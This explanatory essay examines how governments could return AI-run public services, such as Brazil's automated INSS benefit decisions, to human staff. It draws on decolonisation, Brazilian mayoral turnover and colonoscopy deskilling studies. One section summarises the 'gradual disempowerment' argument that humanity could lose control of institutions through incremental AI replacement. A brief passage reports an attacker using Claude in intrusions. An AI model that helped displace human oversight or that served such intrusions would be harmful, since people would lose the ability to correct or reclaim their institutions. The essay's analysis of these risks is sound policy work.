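# Unwinding AI-managed institutions: lessons from abrupt and phased handovers of government

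## What unwinding an AI-managed institution means

An AI-managed institution is an organisation in which artificial intelligence systems make or prepare most routine decisions, and which could not maintain its service if those systems stopped today. The AI may be a large language model, like those behind chatbots, or older software that sorts new cases using patterns learned from past ones. Unwinding the institution means reducing its reliance on AI until people, or simpler systems they control, can run it.

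Few public bodies fit the definition completely, though many are moving towards it. Agencies in Asia and the Pacific already use AI to process applications and support decisions, according to UNDP's *AI for the next generation of public services* (2025). Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes how AI is changing the US government piece by piece, largely without the public noticing, and adds that people and machines have long run many benefit programmes together. The General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the US government, announced in April 2026 that it would automate a million hours of work a year. It had already cut nearly 40 percent of its staff since October 2024, according to Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026). If the automation works poorly,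 many of the people who might have taken the work back will have left.

### From advice to decision

Institutions rely on AI to different degrees. At the low end, the AI advises and a person decides. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, gave its social workers a tool to help them choose which families to investigate for child maltreatment. *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* (Green, 2025) recounts that caseworkers often ignored the tool because it predicted a child's safety over two years, while they were worried about immediate danger. An office could switch off a tool like that and notice little change.

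Further along, the AI prepares the decision and a person signs it off. Judges in China's "smart courts" receive an automated analysis of the case file, similar past rulings and a recommended outcome. The American military's Maven Smart System, built by contractors led by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, labels objects on the battlefield and suggests ways to strike them. Officially, the system advises and human operators choose. The Independent Media Institute article cites an official's figures of more than 5,000 targets a day in the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every seventeen seconds, compared with fewer than 100 a day before Maven. A handful of operators now do what took thousands of people two decades ago, and at that pace it is hard to see how they could examine each suggestion for long.

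Sign-off is a weaker safeguard than it seems, even when reviewers have time. Green argues that people are bad at telling good AI advice from bad and tend to trust it too much. Police in the United States have arrested Black men based on facial recognition matches that were plainly wrong. Adding an explanation to the AI's output makes people more likely to accept incorrect advice.

At the far end the AI decides alone, as it does for some claims at Brazil's social security institute, INSS. An internal audit, *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), reports that between January and June 2025 INSS's systems closed 543,419 claims for six kinds of benefit, including pensions and maternity pay, without an official's decision. They refused 280,231 of these, a little over half. An applicant fills in an online form, and software compares the answers with government databases and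 notes any discrepancies. If the resulting combination of features matches a stored "scenario", a program follows a preset rule to pass the claim to the benefits system for a decision, ask for more documents or reject the claim outright. Machine learning is used earlier, when a separate tool groups similar pending claims to find new scenarios that could be handled automatically.

INSS presented this as an expansion of digital services "with a focus on people", and set a target of deciding 55 percent of all completed benefit claims automatically by the end of 2025. The auditors found that the institute had not formally documented the scenarios. They examined 261 refusals and traced 110 to answers on the form that conflicted with the applicant's attachments or the contributions register. An official reading the file might have caught many of these conflicts. The academic study *Balancing efficiency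 and public interest* makes a similar point, that INSS's automated system does not look for ways to resolve unusual cases as a public servant can.

Albania's Diella is far more famous than the Brazilian system but does far less. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister that would "manage and award all public tenders", in the words of The New Daily's *AI bot appointed as minister to foil corruption* (2025). Diella had begun that January as a chatbot helping citizens use the government's online portal. Five months after the announcement it was technically still a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, that no public evidence showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. By August 2026 the plan had been reduced to Diella eventually helping to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders, and the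 government had not yet fully explained how, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The law never made the software answerable for anything. The presidential decree appointing the government gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, the Tirana Times reported. On the evidence so far, there is almost nothing in Diella to unwind, whereas unwinding the Brazilian system would be a serious undertaking.

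This scale ranks systems by who makes the decisions, but the difficulty of withdrawing one depends more on whether anyone can still do the work by other means. Maven's few operators could not produce nearly as much without it, even though it leaves the decisions to people.

### Reasons to withdraw

The most obvious reason to unwind an AI-managed institution is that it has failed. In the Netherlands, a self-learning system at the tax administration wrongly penalised thousands of families. As a result, some were ruined financially and some lost custody of their children. In 2016, Arkansas automated its assessments of home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Support for vulnerable people fell abruptly, and the matter went to federal court.

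Security is another concern. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported in 2025 that an attacker, probably backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to break into 30 organisations, including government agencies, and had succeeded in several cases. This suggests a risk for AI-managed institutions, since someone who gained control of software that closes claims without human review could alter many outcomes before an official looked at one.

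A government may also find that it depends on a supplier it does not control. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that a British act of parliament already contains text from a language model. The models behind such products come from the United States and China. Diella runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. Contracts can make the dependence worse. An agency that has not secured access to logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene may be "buying functionality while surrendering control", as the attorney Arthur Sidney puts it in a Nextgov commentary, *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*. Either side can also cause the supplier relationship to break down, as happened when US officials labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over the military's use of Claude.

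Voters may also decide that they want people to do the job, even if the AI is performing well. A government elected on that promise would have to carry it out. This may be the most awkward case, because the public would face delays without seeing any fault repaired.

### Gradual disempowerment

A more general reason also applies to AI that works as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its societies without any AI rebelling, through a long series of decisions to replace people with AI that each seemed reasonable.

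The argument begins with why institutions serve people at all. On the whole, economies and states produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will. People deliberately keep them in line by voting, striking, and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people entirely, though this constraint is easy to miss because it has always been there. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' labour, for example, has a reason to keep them productive and to give them some say.

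A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would depend less on its citizens and lose much of its reason to care whether they had representation. Elections might continue, but the government would have less reason to respond to them. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI would follow those rewards more efficiently than human staff do. The damage would then spread from one system to another, because firms that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on influencing policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy makes them richer still. Eventually, people would be unable to command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and they might have no means of reversing this.

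Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may notice they are handing control to AI and still not stop, because a company or government that keeps people in charge falls behind competitors that do not. The tools people might use to resist, such as the state or the culture, are under the same pressure. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers stop investing in a job's skills once it looks likely to be automated. This may be the paper's most important detail for unwinding, because the skills can disappear before the AI has taken over.

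All of this is theory, and its central step is untested because nobody has observed a state that does not need its population. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past depended on people, which left their subjects some influence.

The main objection is that people can hand over work without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A minister who delegates to a civil service, for example, is still in charge. The paper treats a loss of influence as an existential matter only when it is permanent and no realistic way back remains.

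The objection is sound, so the question is whether those rights and options still work in practice. A right to decide means little if officials approve whatever appears on the screen. The option to replace the AI is lost once the last people who knew the job have retired. An institution that can no longer be unwound has lost control of its work rather than just delegating it, whatever its statutes say about who is in charge.

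### The case for leaving the AI in place

Unwinding causes disruption, and for some institutions the disruption may be too great. INSS receives more than a million new claims a month and began 2025 with about 1.5 million waiting, some 900,000 of them for longer than 45 days. It had lost staff capacity over the previous decade, yet the average time to grant a benefit fell to about 35 days in October 2025, according to its annual review, *Relatório de Avaliação do Plano Anual de Ação 2025* (2026). Automation doesn't account for all of the improvement, since INSS also added around 1,600 staff between 2023 and 2025 and put more medical assessments online. Still, the automated decisions in the audit come to about 90,000 a month. If the software stopped, those claims would go to officials who already cannot keep up, and pensioners, widows and new mothers would be left waiting.

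In medicine or emergency services, delay could kill people. In Arkansas, support collapsed when the state abruptly changed its assessment method, and an equally abrupt change back could do the same harm.

The AI may also be better at the work. Supporters of government automation expect fewer errors, less political bias and more consistent decisions. An AI also does not take bribes, which was Rama's argument for Diella. Albanian prosecutors now accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders for kickbacks. The accusations are embarrassing for the project, but they hardly show that tenders would be less corrupt if officials ran them.

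Agencies often lack the evidence needed to weigh these arguments. INSS measured the performance of its automation only by the share of claims the system closed, without separating grants from refusals. The INSS auditors found that in 78 of the 261 refusals they examined, the applicant had applied again, one of them ten times in six months, so the new claims offset part of the apparent saving. The audit covered only automatic decisions and gives no error rate for officials' decisions for comparison.

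One episode hints at how human and automated work fit together at INSS. The agency had been paying staff a bonus for clearing extra tasks, including changes to existing benefits. After the bonus scheme stopped in October 2025, the average age of pending requests for such changes rose from 42 days to 52 by December. According to the INSS review, automation reduced the effect but could not make up for the lost human effort. The episode tested the removal of human labour, but an unwinding would need a test of removing the software, and INSS has not published one.

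### Stopping, replacing and returning

People use "getting rid of the AI" to mean three different actions. One is stopping the AI, so that it no longer acts. This takes a switch and somebody with the authority to use it, which is less common than one might expect. According to the Nextgov commentary, American agencies buy systems without settling who may pause, override or suspend them. Stopping the AI prevents it from doing further harm, but nobody is then doing its work.

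Unwinding here means returning an institution's work from AI to people. Stopping the AI or replacing it with another may be a step along the way, but only returning the work to people addresses the worry about disempowerment. Replacing the AI gets the work done again and can be the right response to a faulty model or an unreliable supplier, but the institution remains AI-managed and its staff know no more about the job than before. Returning the work is slower and harder because it requires people who know what to do and have the records they need.

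Some terms from older transfers of power help describe unwinding. The outgoing operator runs the institution before the handover, and the incoming operator must run it afterwards. In older transfers, the outgoing operator was, for example, a colonial service, a foreign army or a canal company. At INSS it would be the automated routine. In an abrupt handover, the outgoing operator leaves before the incoming one has had time to prepare or practise. A phased handover happens in planned stages, with both operators present for part of the time.

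Parallel capacity means the staff, skills, records and tools that could do the work while the outgoing operator is still doing it. For INSS, this would mean having enough officials who can decide a pension claim from the documents before anyone turns the software off. Parallel capacity differs from a fallback, which keeps a service running, perhaps more slowly, when the AI is unavailable. A fallback might get an office through a bad week by handling urgent cases on paper, but it would not be enough to process a million claims a month for years.

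Legitimacy is the acceptance, by the public and by staff, that those in charge have the right to decide. Rama gave a good account of why AI lacks it when he spoke to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, a year after appointing Diella. *Rama* (2026), in the Kosovo newspaper Zëri, reports him saying that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. But human officials do not automatically have legitimacy either. Citizens who remember slow or corrupt officials may not welcome them back, and an incoming operator that loses a month's pension payments will not keep much goodwill.

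Almost no institution has yet gone from AI back to human control, but there have been many handovers from one human administration to another, from the end of empires to a change of mayor. Some went well, while others wrecked the services they were meant to pass on. What can we learn from them about returning an institution from AI to people?

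## Weighing the evidence on sudden and phased handovers

Some of the best-known sudden handovers went badly. When Guinea chose immediate independence in 1958, France withdrew its civil servants and took government files with it. Most European officials in the Belgian Congo fled or had to leave around the time of independence. But both countries had other troubles, and nobody can observe how either would have fared with a slower transfer, so these two cases can't show whether slower handovers are safer, for empires or for AI-managed institutions. To test whether abruptness causes harm, researchers need to measure it across many cases and separate its effects from those of whatever caused it.

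### Measuring abruptness

*Measuring the Impacts of Colonialism* (Ziltener, Künzler and Walter, 2017) contains the most direct attempt to measure how gradually colonial powers transferred the administration. Its data set describes colonial rule in 83 countries of Africa and Asia using 15 indicators. The indicator for the transfer covers the bureaucracy, the courts and the security forces, but not the legislature.

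Each country receives one of three codes. The 52 countries with code 0 had a planned, coordinated and very gradual transfer, or the question does not apply to them. The 16 with code 1 had a transfer at short notice but without conflict. The remaining 15, with code 2, had a very quick, disruptive and disorderly transfer.

Botswana is a clear case of a gradual transfer. It put efficient administration ahead of replacing foreign officials with Africans, and it trained local civil servants and promoted them on merit. Other cases are harder to judge. Just after independence, 44.5 percent of civil servants in Malaysia were still British, compared with 34.2 percent in Pakistan, 18.9 percent in Ceylon, 7.3 percent in India and none in Burma. A low figure could mean that local officials had already taken over or that the British had left before anyone was ready to replace them, so the coders could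 not classify these handovers from staffing figures alone.

Disorderly transfers were more common where there had been more violence, under direct rule (in which colonial officials did not govern through local rulers), and in colonies that traded mainly with the colonising country. British colonies had gradual transfers more often than others. Ziltener and colleagues describe the correlation with violence as high, but for most of these relationships they report only statistical significance, not the size of the correlation.

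One weakness of the code is that 0 covers both gradual transfers and cases where there was nothing to transfer. Mongolia, for example, had no modern colonial ruler, and six other countries in the sample, including Japan, Turkey and Thailand, lost some sovereignty through unequal treaties but never became colonies in the full sense. If all seven have code 0, at most 45 countries had a gradual transfer. The true number may be lower. European governments hoped for peaceful transitions lasting decades, but Jansen and Osterhammel (2017), in *Decolonization*, write that only a few were so orderly.

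The definition of code 2 is a more serious problem. The project's *Codebook (German/English)* describes transfers with this code as quick, disorderly and "konfliktiv", meaning marked by conflict, so some of the correlation with violence is built into the measure. The coders' notes also contrast a long-planned transfer with a rushed one that leaves no intact administration or legal system behind. Anyone who used the code to test whether haste weakens an administration would therefore be partly assuming the answer.

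### War, haste and weak states

Even if researchers fixed these problems and found that countries with abrupt handovers had weaker governments afterwards, it would be hard to blame the abruptness. Abrupt handovers did not happen to countries at random, which statisticians call a selection problem.

War is the clearest example, because it may cause both a disorderly exit and a weak state. Mozambique fought Portugal for its independence, and most of its European civil servants fled or had to leave around the time it came. Such a war destroys property, kills capable people and leaves armed groups behind, any of which could weaken a state for years. It also rules out a planned transfer, as Ziltener and colleagues acknowledge.

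An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Out of 40 colonies, half fight a war of independence. Of the colonies at war, 80 percent end up with a weak state, compared with 20 percent of those at peace, regardless of how the colonial power leaves. The exit is disorderly in 15 of the 20 colonies at war and in 5 of the 20 at peace. Weak states therefore follow 13 of the 20 disorderly exits and 7 of the 20 orderly ones. Disorderly exits appear to almost double the risk, even though the manner of leaving made no difference to any colony.

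The usual remedy, comparing the outcomes of orderly and disorderly exits only among colonies that fought wars, fails here because hardly any of those colonies could have had an orderly exit. The data set also includes only 15 disorderly transfers, too few to divide much further.

Direct rule may similarly distort the comparison between sudden and phased handovers. A colony where foreigners held most of the responsible posts would have few experienced local administrators at independence, whether the foreigners took one year to leave or five. Officials may also flee because the state is already collapsing, rather than cause the collapse by leaving. Iraq is no easier to interpret, because the 2003 purge of its officials came immediately after an invasion.

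Careful comparisons of individual countries have the same problem. The sociologist Harold Kerbo, whom Ziltener and colleagues quote, contrasts Malaysia, where the British stayed for several years to advise the new government, with Burma, which they left abruptly and which soon fell into political violence. Kerbo considers the manner of leaving crucial to later development in the region. But the British also helped fight a communist insurgency in Malaysia, and Kerbo attributes Burma's violence mainly to internal conflicts that the British had helped rekindle. The comparison fits the view that phasing helps, but it cannot separate the effect of British advice from that of British military support.

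### What happened after independence

No later study appears to use the three-point code to explain how well states performed. The closest research is instead about whether independence itself changed anything.

In *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?*, Lee and Paine (2017) studied former colonies of Western European powers that became independent between 1945 and 1989. They compared each territory before and after independence, while allowing for changes that affected all territories in the same year. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as geography, which would distort a comparison of Botswana with Burma. Independence made no systematic difference to the outbreak of internal wars, government revenue per person or income per person.

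Lee and Paine also looked separately at a stage that resembles a phased handover. Before full independence, many colonies had a period in which local leaders ran internal affairs while the colonial power kept control of defence and foreign policy, as in Ghana from 1954 to 1957. Democracy improved sharply around this time. The average score on an index from 0 to 1 rose from 0.151 five years before independence to 0.295 at independence, then slipped to 0.276 over the next ten years. However, they found no clear effect of this self-rule on war, revenue or income.

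These null results are evidence against the assumption that a transition period improves everything, but they are weaker evidence that it improves nothing. The estimate for internal wars, for instance, suggests fewer of them during self-rule, but its margin of error includes no effect. National revenue and income are also only indirect measures of how well an office does its daily work, since a state could collect as much tax as before while its pension service failed.

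Dharmapala and Suesse (2025), in *Decolonization, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity*, came closer to measuring administrative ability by looking at taxes that are relatively hard to collect and need more administrative machinery. Using African records from 1900 to 2015, they found that revenue from these taxes rose substantially, starting about five or six years after decolonisation. The countries had shown no sign of a different trend beforehand, and the result held when they accounted for armed conflicts and coups. They think the best explanation is that citizens were more willing to pay taxes to a government they saw as legitimate.

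This need not contradict Lee and Paine, who counted all government revenue and included countries outside Africa. It suggests that an incoming operator can do some jobs better than the outgoing one, though the improvement may take years. But Dharmapala and Suesse tested the effect of independence, so their result doesn't show whether countries with gradual transfers did better than those without.

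A related debate is whether countries should build a strong state before they become democratic. *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, an article by political scientists in The Loop, tests this "state first" view on data from 1789 to 2019. It finds little support for the view and proposes that democratising with weak institutions does not harm economic growth. This counts against a general rule that institutions must be capable before control is handed over, but growth is a poor measure of whether a particular public service kept running.

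### Close elections in Brazil

Changes of mayor, a much smaller kind of handover, provide better evidence on cause and effect. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) studied Brazilian municipalities, where a new party in the town hall can replace many of the people who run local services. They focused on schools, for which Brazil has good records.

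Simply comparing towns that changed party with towns that did not would raise the selection problem again. Voters may throw out a mayor because the schools are getting worse, and the new party would then appear to have caused a decline that had already begun. Akhtari and colleagues therefore compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. When a few votes decide an election, the result is close to random, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be much alike.

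The method is called a regression discontinuity design. Researchers plot an outcome, such as test scores, against the governing party's margin of victory or defeat. They fit one line to the towns where it lost and another to the towns where it won, and measure the gap between the lines at a margin of zero. In its basic form, the equation is:

Y = α + βT + γM + δTM + ε

Here Y is the test score and M is the governing party's share of the vote minus its strongest opponent's. T is 1 if the governing party lost and 0 if it won. The terms with γ and δ let scores change with the margin at a different rate on each side of zero, and ε is everything else that affects a score. At a margin of zero those two terms are zero, so β is the effect of a change of party.

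The design works only if the towns on either side of zero are alike. The 2018 working paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco reports several checks. Towns did not bunch just above zero, as they might if governing parties could rig close results. In the year before the election, only one of 42 characteristics differed significantly at the threshold, and test scores and staff turnover did not.

A change in the mayor's party led to a large turnover of staff. Brazilian mayors have considerable power over municipal schools, and around 60 percent of headmasters are political appointees. A year after the election, the share of schools with a new headmaster was 28 percentage points higher where the party had changed. The share of teachers new to their school was 11 points higher, compared with the usual 46 percent over two years. Schools didn't gain teachers overall, since about as many extra teachers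 left as arrived. Staff also changed in several services outside education, at both managerial and lower levels.

Test scores were 0.08 standard deviations lower among fourth-graders and 0.05 lower among eighth-graders. A fall of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the national range to about the 47th percentile. That is roughly a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education programmes, and it applied across whole school systems. The exam took place in November, only eleven months after a new mayor would normally have taken office.

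### Was it the change of staff?

A new mayor changes many things, so lower scores alone do not show that staff turnover was to blame. Akhtari and colleagues could compare municipal schools with state and federal schools in the same towns, where the mayor has no power over staff. A local recession or crime wave that harmed pupils should have harmed them in those schools too.

In non-municipal schools, which the mayor does not control, a change of party had no significant effect on test scores or on the replacement of headmasters or teachers. For fourth-graders, the effect on test scores differed between municipal and non-municipal schools by 0.095 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time. The evidence for eighth-graders is weaker. Their scores in non-municipal schools fell by only 0.017 standard deviations, according to the online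 appendix by Akhtari and colleagues, but the results in the working paper do not rule out an equal effect in both kinds of school.

Lower spending does not explain the fall either, since total municipal spending did not decline and the share going to education briefly rose. It also made no difference whether the winning party was on the left or the right.

Part of the explanation may be that the new staff were less qualified. The headmasters had on average 1.8 fewer years of experience in the role, and the share of teachers with a degree was 7.3 percentage points lower. Akhtari and colleagues estimate that this accounts for only some of the damage. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training and less collaboration, which suggests that breaking up a working team does harm in itself.

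In poorer municipalities, a new party in office raised the rate of headmaster replacement by 39 percentage points, compared with 13 in richer ones. If the replacements caused the fall in scores, scores should have fallen much more in the poorer municipalities, but the estimates were too imprecise to show a difference. Akhtari and colleagues suggest that scores there were already so low that they had less room to fall. That is plausible, but the link between staff changes and scores remains less certain than the link between elections and scores.

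Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main result from Brazil with only minor computational differences and found it generally robust to other ways of running the analysis. But when Gallegos applied the same design to Chile, a change of party had no detectable effect on test scores. Taking the two countries together, Gallegos calls the effect "weakly negative". Chilean mayors might replace fewer school staff, which would fit the Brazilian explanation, but the lack of an effect could have other causes.

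For someone planning an unwinding, the Brazilian study's main limitation is that it compares a handover with no handover, rather than a fast handover with a slow one. It shows that replacing many of the people who run a service can make it worse, even when the buildings, the budget and a good part of the staff remain. Nobody tested whether a longer overlap between the old and new headmasters would have helped, though it seems reasonable to expect so. Some of the harm may also begin before the new team arrives, since Toral found in *Turnover* that health services in Brazilian towns declined while defeated mayors were still in office.

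Fourth-grade scores remained somewhat lower three and five years after the 2008 election, but by then the estimates were no longer statistically significant, so they do not establish whether the schools recovered.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of this research involved AI. Whether it applies depends on how much an AI system resembles a departing official, and the resemblance is closer in some respects than in others.

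| Feature | Handover between people | Handover from AI to people | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working knowledge | Departing officials know how the work is done in practice | The software holds rules and learned patterns that staff may never have used | Yes. The incoming operator has to learn the job before it can run the service alone |
| Continuity of service | Schools must open, and ships must pass through Suez or Panama | Claims and emergencies keep arriving | Yes. Neither operator can close for a year to prepare |
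| Copying | An official who leaves takes the experience along | An agency can keep an exact copy, if it has the necessary rights and equipment | No. Departure need not destroy the ability to do the work |
| Standby | Former officials find other jobs, and recalling them may be politically impossible | The software can wait unused, though its rules and data become outdated | Only partly. Going back may be much easier |
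| Working side by side | Overlap requires two sets of salaries and some goodwill | The AI can process the same cases as its human successors at little extra cost | Only partly. Overlap is cheaper and can last longer |
| Ability of the successor | New officials can catch up with experience | People may remain slower than the AI, and sometimes less accurate | No. Some of the loss may be permanent |

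The entries about people rest on history. Those about AI rest mostly on how software works.

The most encouraging difference is that a government may be able to keep a copy of the system, though that depends on who controls it. An agency that holds the code for a program of preset rules, like the one that decides benefit claims at Brazil's INSS, could store it and restart it later. If OpenAI withdrew its models from Albania's Diella, the government would have no copy to restart, and its position would be more like Guinea's.

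A copy also preserves the ability to do the work without passing on any understanding of it. A British official who stayed on in Malaysia could explain to a new colleague why the office handled certain cases as it did, but stored software may not be able to. Officials at INSS, for example, might have to work out the reasoning behind its undocumented scenarios.

After a handover, the outgoing AI can serve as a backstop that can still step in. This is useful if the agency is unwinding a system that performs well. It is much less useful if the agency is removing the AI because an attacker has tampered with it or because it makes harmful mistakes, since the AI may then be unfit to use even if it is still available.

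How much capacity an institution loses in unwinding depends most on the successor's ability. A new headmaster in Brazil starts with less experience but gains more each year, and Dharmapala and Suesse found that independent African states became better at collecting difficult taxes. These findings give some reason to hope that the loss from a handover is temporary. An official deciding pension claims will also improve with practice, but will never read files as fast as a computer. Some of the loss will therefore fade as people learn the job, but some will last because they need more time or more colleagues to do the same amount of work. A phased handover can reduce the temporary loss. The lasting loss calls for more staff, simpler rules or public acceptance of a slower service, and the history of handovers between people offers little guidance on how large it will be.

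### The right to rule

The colonial comparison also has a moral limit. Colonised peoples had a right to govern themselves, whether or not their administrations were ready. The UN General Assembly declared in 1960 that a lack of preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Even conclusive evidence that gradual transfers produced better tax offices would not have justified prolonging foreign rule to improve them.

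Phased handovers also suited the colonial powers. The long transitions that Jansen and Osterhammel describe were a European hope, partly because they would keep Europe in control of its own exit. A party that benefits from the existing arrangement is a poor judge of when its successor is ready. A company that sells an AI system to a government has a similar interest in concluding that the staff need more time before they take over.

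An AI system has no people of its own whose self-government is at stake, and today's systems have no recognised claim to keep a public job. The people who depend on the institution have a claim both to a say in how it is run and to a pension that arrives on time. These claims can conflict if only the AI can deliver the pension.

Decolonisation suggests a way to reconcile the evidence for sudden and phased handovers, because authority and administrative work could be transferred at different times. Ziltener and Künzler's *Impacts of Colonialism* dates the end of colonial rule to when a sovereign government, rather than the colonial power, decided whether foreign administrators should be there, even if they were still present. Malaysia was independent while nearly half its civil servants were British, because its own government could decide whether to keep them. A public institution could likewise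 immediately take back the power to change or dismiss its AI, then take back the work at a pace its staff can manage.

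## Finding out what the institution can still do without the AI

Staff can take work back from an AI only as fast as they can learn or relearn to do it, so the first step is to find out how much they can still do. An audit of dependence lists what the AI does, what would stop without it, and who or what could take over. Auditors then test these findings, because a contingency plan may rely on people who left years ago.

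### A method from finance

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sets out a method for banks and other financial firms in Britain and the European Union. Most rules and standards for AI concern whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, but a system can be all three even if the firm cannot do without it. Separate financial rules require firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each they could tolerate, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. Shelby applies these rules to AI in five steps.

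The firm first lists every AI component behind each important service. Many are easy to miss because they were built into purchased software, or because a small team added them without telling whoever keeps the register.

Next, the firm classifies each component by how critical it is and how easily it could be replaced. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort. It is "degradable" if a reduced service could continue without it, for example through manual work or fixed rules. It is "irreducible" if the service would stop without it. Shelby sorts the results into four tiers.

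| Tier | Dependence on the AI | Main treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no workable alternative | Inform the board, plan for the loss of the supplier and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | Critical, but another system or a reduced service could take over | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Not critical, with no workable alternative | Make sure it does not spread into critical work |
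| 4 | Not critical and easy to replace | Ordinary monitoring |

The third step is to set limits for errors as well as for interruptions. A lending model that starts receiving applications from a new type of customer may still answer every application on time while its decisions get steadily worse, and a monitor that checks only whether the system is running won't detect the problem. The firm therefore has to decide in advance how many errors count as a failure, and check the model's decisions for errors.

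Shelby considers the fourth step, which deals with fallbacks, both the most important and the most neglected. The rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People count as a fallback only if their posts are filled, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it decay, the fallback is "fictional" and the component is irreducible, regardless of what is written in the register.

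Finally, the firm adds up everything that depends on the same supplier, since several minor uses could fail together.

One of Shelby's examples shows how a firm can become more dependent on an AI without deciding to. The firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' routine questions and keeps a contact centre that could answer them instead, which puts the assistant in Tier 2. The assistant works well, so managers are tempted to shrink the contact centre. If they cut it too far, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though nobody has changed the software.

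Shelby does not test the framework empirically. The examples are stylised, the tiers rest on judgement, and nobody has shown that firms using the tiers cope better when they lose an AI system. The support is indirect, in that British regulators already require firms to map what their services depend on and to test whether those services could continue. The rule about fallbacks needs little proof, since an unstaffed office cannot decide claims. Shelby does not answer the empirical question of how much practice is enough.

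An agency planning to unwind its AI would have to change Shelby's method in two ways. It could not follow Shelby in counting a rival company's model as a substitute. It would also have to record how long each fallback would last, because Shelby treats the loss of the AI mainly as a temporary disruption.

### How the ability disappears

Cutting posts is the most visible way to lose capacity, and managers may do it because the AI is performing well. Staff who stay can also lose their skills. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, defines deskilling as the gradual loss of a skill through long disuse. Each decision to let the AI handle a task may be sensible, but together these decisions remove the practice needed to maintain the skill. Restoring that practice is, in principle, a simple remedy.

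That remedy does not work for staff who never had the skill. Someone who joined a benefits office after automation may have approved thousands of the AI's proposed decisions without ever working through a claim from the documents. They need someone who knows the job to teach them from the beginning.

Records can become unusable too. An AI system may store a refused claim as a set of scores and codes, with no reason that an official could check or explain to the applicant. Brazil's INSS already has a version of this problem with its undocumented scenarios.

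These accounts of lost posts, untrained recruits and unreadable records are based on how offices and software work. Researchers have mostly measured how skills fade.

### Skill loss among doctors

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

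Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

Anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result of a before-and-after comparison, and in this case a good deal changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. On days when doctors had AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive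 even with AI, but the figures would look similar if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Other measures were mixed. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the field evidence that people become less capable without AI consists of one contested observational study, a comparison with aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

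The Polish doctors also never stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the doctors in a Norwegian trial did. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

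| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose skill while they are using AI on other days and regain it once the AI is gone. That would be very good news for anyone planning an unwinding, but the trial did not test this explanation directly.

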